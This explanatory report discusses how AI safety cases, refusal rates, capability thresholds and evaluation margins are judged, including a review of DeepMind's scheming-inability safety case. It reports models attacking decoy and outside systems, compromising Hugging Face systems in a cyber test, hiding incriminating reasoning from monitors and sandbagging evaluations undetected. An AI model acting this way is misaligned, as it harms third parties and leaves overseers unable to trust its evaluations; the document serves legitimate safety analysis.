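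How much a refusal rate matters therefore depends on what the model can do and how it is released. Bowen and colleagues argue that a model without dangerous abilities may be acceptable to release even if it agrees to harmful requests, because it can't help much with them. A model that has those abilities but reliably refuses to use them may be acceptable on the company's own servers, but not as an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

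### What counts for and against each claim

A safety case usually depends on several narrower claims. The table lists the evidence for six common ones. For claims about rates, the third column gives strong evidence against the claim, not a strict refutation.

| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it | What is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure never occurs | A check of every case, or a proof from the design | One reproduced failure | How rare the failure is |
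| It is rarer than a stated rate in ordinary use | A large enough random sample of uses with few or no failures | More failures in a random sample than the rate allows | The success rate in an attack contest |
| An attacker with a stated budget can't cause it | Failed searches with at least that budget, by a team that finds known weaknesses | One success within the budget | The failure rate among ordinary users |
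| The model lacks the ability | Failure despite strong elicitation, with checks for sandbagging | One genuine success under the stated conditions | Refusals |
| The tool treats groups alike on average | A paired audit whose whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance | A gap clearly larger than the margin | A list of unequal pairs that all go one way |
| The new version is safer than the old | A lower failure rate on the same cases, with the same attempts and an equally accurate judge | A higher rate under those conditions | One failure by either version |

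Comparisons between versions can be misleading because the result can depend on the cases tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tests gave the models decoy systems to break into while they worked on very hard hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in AISI's hundred supply-chain scenarios, Astra tried to attack outside projects more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because Astra can be safer than Sol in one set of situations and less safe in another. A customer needs to know which set is closer to their own use.

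Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, in which case the true improvement would be smaller than the drop in flags.

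### The same rate for a minor error and a patient attacker

Suppose a model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt. A chatbot with a million ordinary uses a day will average 100 failures a day. If each failure is a wrong opening time that causes a dollar's worth of trouble, the expected harm is $100 a day, or a hundredth of a cent per use. Most companies would accept that and work on something else.

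Now suppose that the failure is an answer that would let a criminal do $10 million of damage. Someone who can send the request 50,000 times will get at least one such answer with probability

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

The expected harm from this one person is about $9.9 million, although the failure rate hasn't changed. Each ordinary user's risk stays at one in 10,000.

If failures are severe enough, a rate of one in 10,000 uses can be unacceptable even without an attacker. If each failure in ordinary use cost $10 million, a small firm with 200 uses a day would face an expected loss of $200,000 a day, compared with two cents a day for the one-dollar error.

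Limiting attempts can help more than improving the model. If the developer suspends an account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to 0.2%. With 100 accounts it rises to 18%, so the developer also needs evidence about how easily people can open new accounts. Without a limit, keeping the chance of success over 50,000 attempts to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 5 million. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take about 15 million random attempts without a failure.

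These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. If failures instead cluster on a few wordings, the attacker has to find one of those wordings, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 50,000 attempts.

### A safety case that a model can't scheme

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's leading model, could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

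The safety case consists of two claims. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth matching that of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and how its developer is using it. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The reviewers used the reasoning behind Kaur's likelihood ratios to weigh the evidence, but they gave their verdicts in words because numerical probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that matters, that it lacks them in actual use.

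Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realize that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation and chose not to act. The reviewers found two of the stealth tests informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it.

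The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests alone can't support a claim this important, however good the tests are. They say systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can show that by testing a system from the outside. The figure is hard to apply because they don't say whether it means one in a billion hours, uses or models. Their objection about sandbagging is stronger because it doesn't depend on a particular standard. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, its scores are only a lower bound on its ability.

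OpenAI's later work makes this objection harder to dismiss. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. This existence proof shows that a current model can sandbag undetected when told to, but not that Astra does so unprompted or that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same ability.

The safety case also relied on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. Only the first meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, but one counterexample is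 enough to refute the claim as worded. Both cases show that a harmful change can get through ordinary checks without being skillfully hidden, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice.

DeepMind had anticipated much of this. The safety case lists sandbagging, overly specific tests, too few human comparisons and weaker oversight of AI than of people among the possible flaws in its argument. DeepMind still expected the conclusion to hold in the near future, and the abstract's wording, "almost certainly incapable", is more cautious than the formal claim's "could not". Shah and colleagues also treat accidents like CrowdStrike's as a separate problem from misalignment, and think ordinary safety engineering makes severe ones very unlikely.

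The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research. DeepMind clarified the main claim early on and had a chance to comment on their draft, but they otherwise had little contact with the company. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which is rather harsh if nobody relied on it for one. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and said that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

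They propose adding other kinds of evidence, such as details of how the company oversees the model, analysis of the model's internal workings, and checks on the company's procedures. This seems right, because better tests would strengthen the second step of the safety case but can't show that human reviewers would notice a bad change.

### What the EU Code asks for

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, sets no maximum failure rate. Each developer has to define and justify its own risk tiers, say in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and then decide on that basis whether to proceed.

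The Code treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so showing that a failure is possible doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. But a developer has to take serious incidents into account throughout a model's life, and what it learns from a single incident can lead it to widen its assessment or start a full new one, even if nobody knows how often such incidents happen.

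Under the Code, developers should also use state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with something simpler. If that condition is read literally, no set of tests that found no dangerous ability could meet it. It is more useful as a rule about effort, under which a simpler test is enough only for a model that is clearly far from having the dangerous ability.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has written a template for companies that want to follow the Code. The template's example of an unacceptable cyber risk begins with a model that "can autonomously execute cyberattacks" of a certain sophistication. A demonstration could show that a model has this ability. The template then weighs test results together with the scale and probability of the possible harm, which a demonstration can't establish.

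### Which thresholds need only a demonstration

Developers also set their own thresholds for adding safeguards. The table lists five, taken from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy. The last column is an interpretation of what each threshold requires.

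| Threshold | What the model must do, in short | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical for hacking, by strategy | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | One or a few genuine attacks |
| OpenAI: Critical for hacking, by exploits | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, without human help | Successes on many different systems |
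| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | A comparison of people with and without the model |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | A broad demonstration for the first; a measurement or forecast for the second |
| OpenAI: High for AI self-improvement | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | A measured effect on research |

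Testing a model against Anthropic's weapons threshold takes a comparison group, as in the uplift trial, because the threshold refers to an ability to help people *significantly*. One success wouldn't prove that, although the word "ability" suggests it could. Developers can't run such a comparison on real weapons, so they have to argue from harmless substitutes like that trial's virus tasks.

The threshold for the pace of research is the most explicitly quantitative. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing in a normal year are together worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace would produce two years of such progress in one, or an 81-fold increase. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects this doubling, so the company doesn't have to wait for a full measurement.

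In August 2026, OpenAI acted without even a demonstration. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, because it still could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the safeguards apply until somebody can show that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI was also cautious because its models had recently compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences.

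By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In expert-led tests, it also broke into a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Those successes are better evidence for this threshold than the perfect score, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had published.

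Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself prevent a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many requests as Sol did, but it can do much more for anyone who gets past its safeguards. If a successful jailbreak of Astra does more than about five times as much damage as one of Sol, the expected harm per attempt is higher for Astra.

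Anthropic's standard for safeguards is a "strong argument" that they are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" by jailbreaking. One jailbreak wouldn't refute that argument. This is sensible because AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a stricter rule would have blocked them all. But outsiders can't easily tell when a result shows that safeguards fall short of the standard. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version had fixed levels of safeguards and a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put them in place.

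### Capability scores as lower bounds

Shah and colleagues call it "naive" to conclude that attackers can't cause harm with a model just because its developer tried to and failed. Weak elicitation and sandbagging both make a model look less capable than it is, so there is a good case for treating its score as a minimum and acting before the score reaches the dangerous level.

Some rules already include such a margin. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the EU Code's pre-release assessment has to allow for gaps in the tests and for the chance that somebody will get around the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its standard safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its danger levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold,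 the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the danger level.

Another approach is to give the red team an advantage. Shah and colleagues suggest telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the safeguards, to make up for the extra effort a real attacker might put in. This is easier to check than an adjustment to the score, because evaluators can state in the report what advantages the team had.

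The size of the margin is harder to decide. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can solve 80% of a set of tasks. If better tools have typically raised a model's score by 15 points after release, and new models gain 10 points between rounds of testing, the margin should be 25 points, which puts the alert at 55%. Outsiders can later check this margin against how much scores rose. But a margin based on past gains doesn't protect against sandbagging, which could hide any amount of ability.

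A margin can also be too wide. A success rate from AISI's undefended cyber ranges may already overstate the danger to a company with a security team, and extra safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing as running them, and it expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. A developer that applied such safeguards to every model would add computing and interruptions for many harmless ones. The margin should be widest where an inability claim is the only protection, as it is for an open-weight model, because the developer can't add safeguards later if the claim turns out to be wrong.
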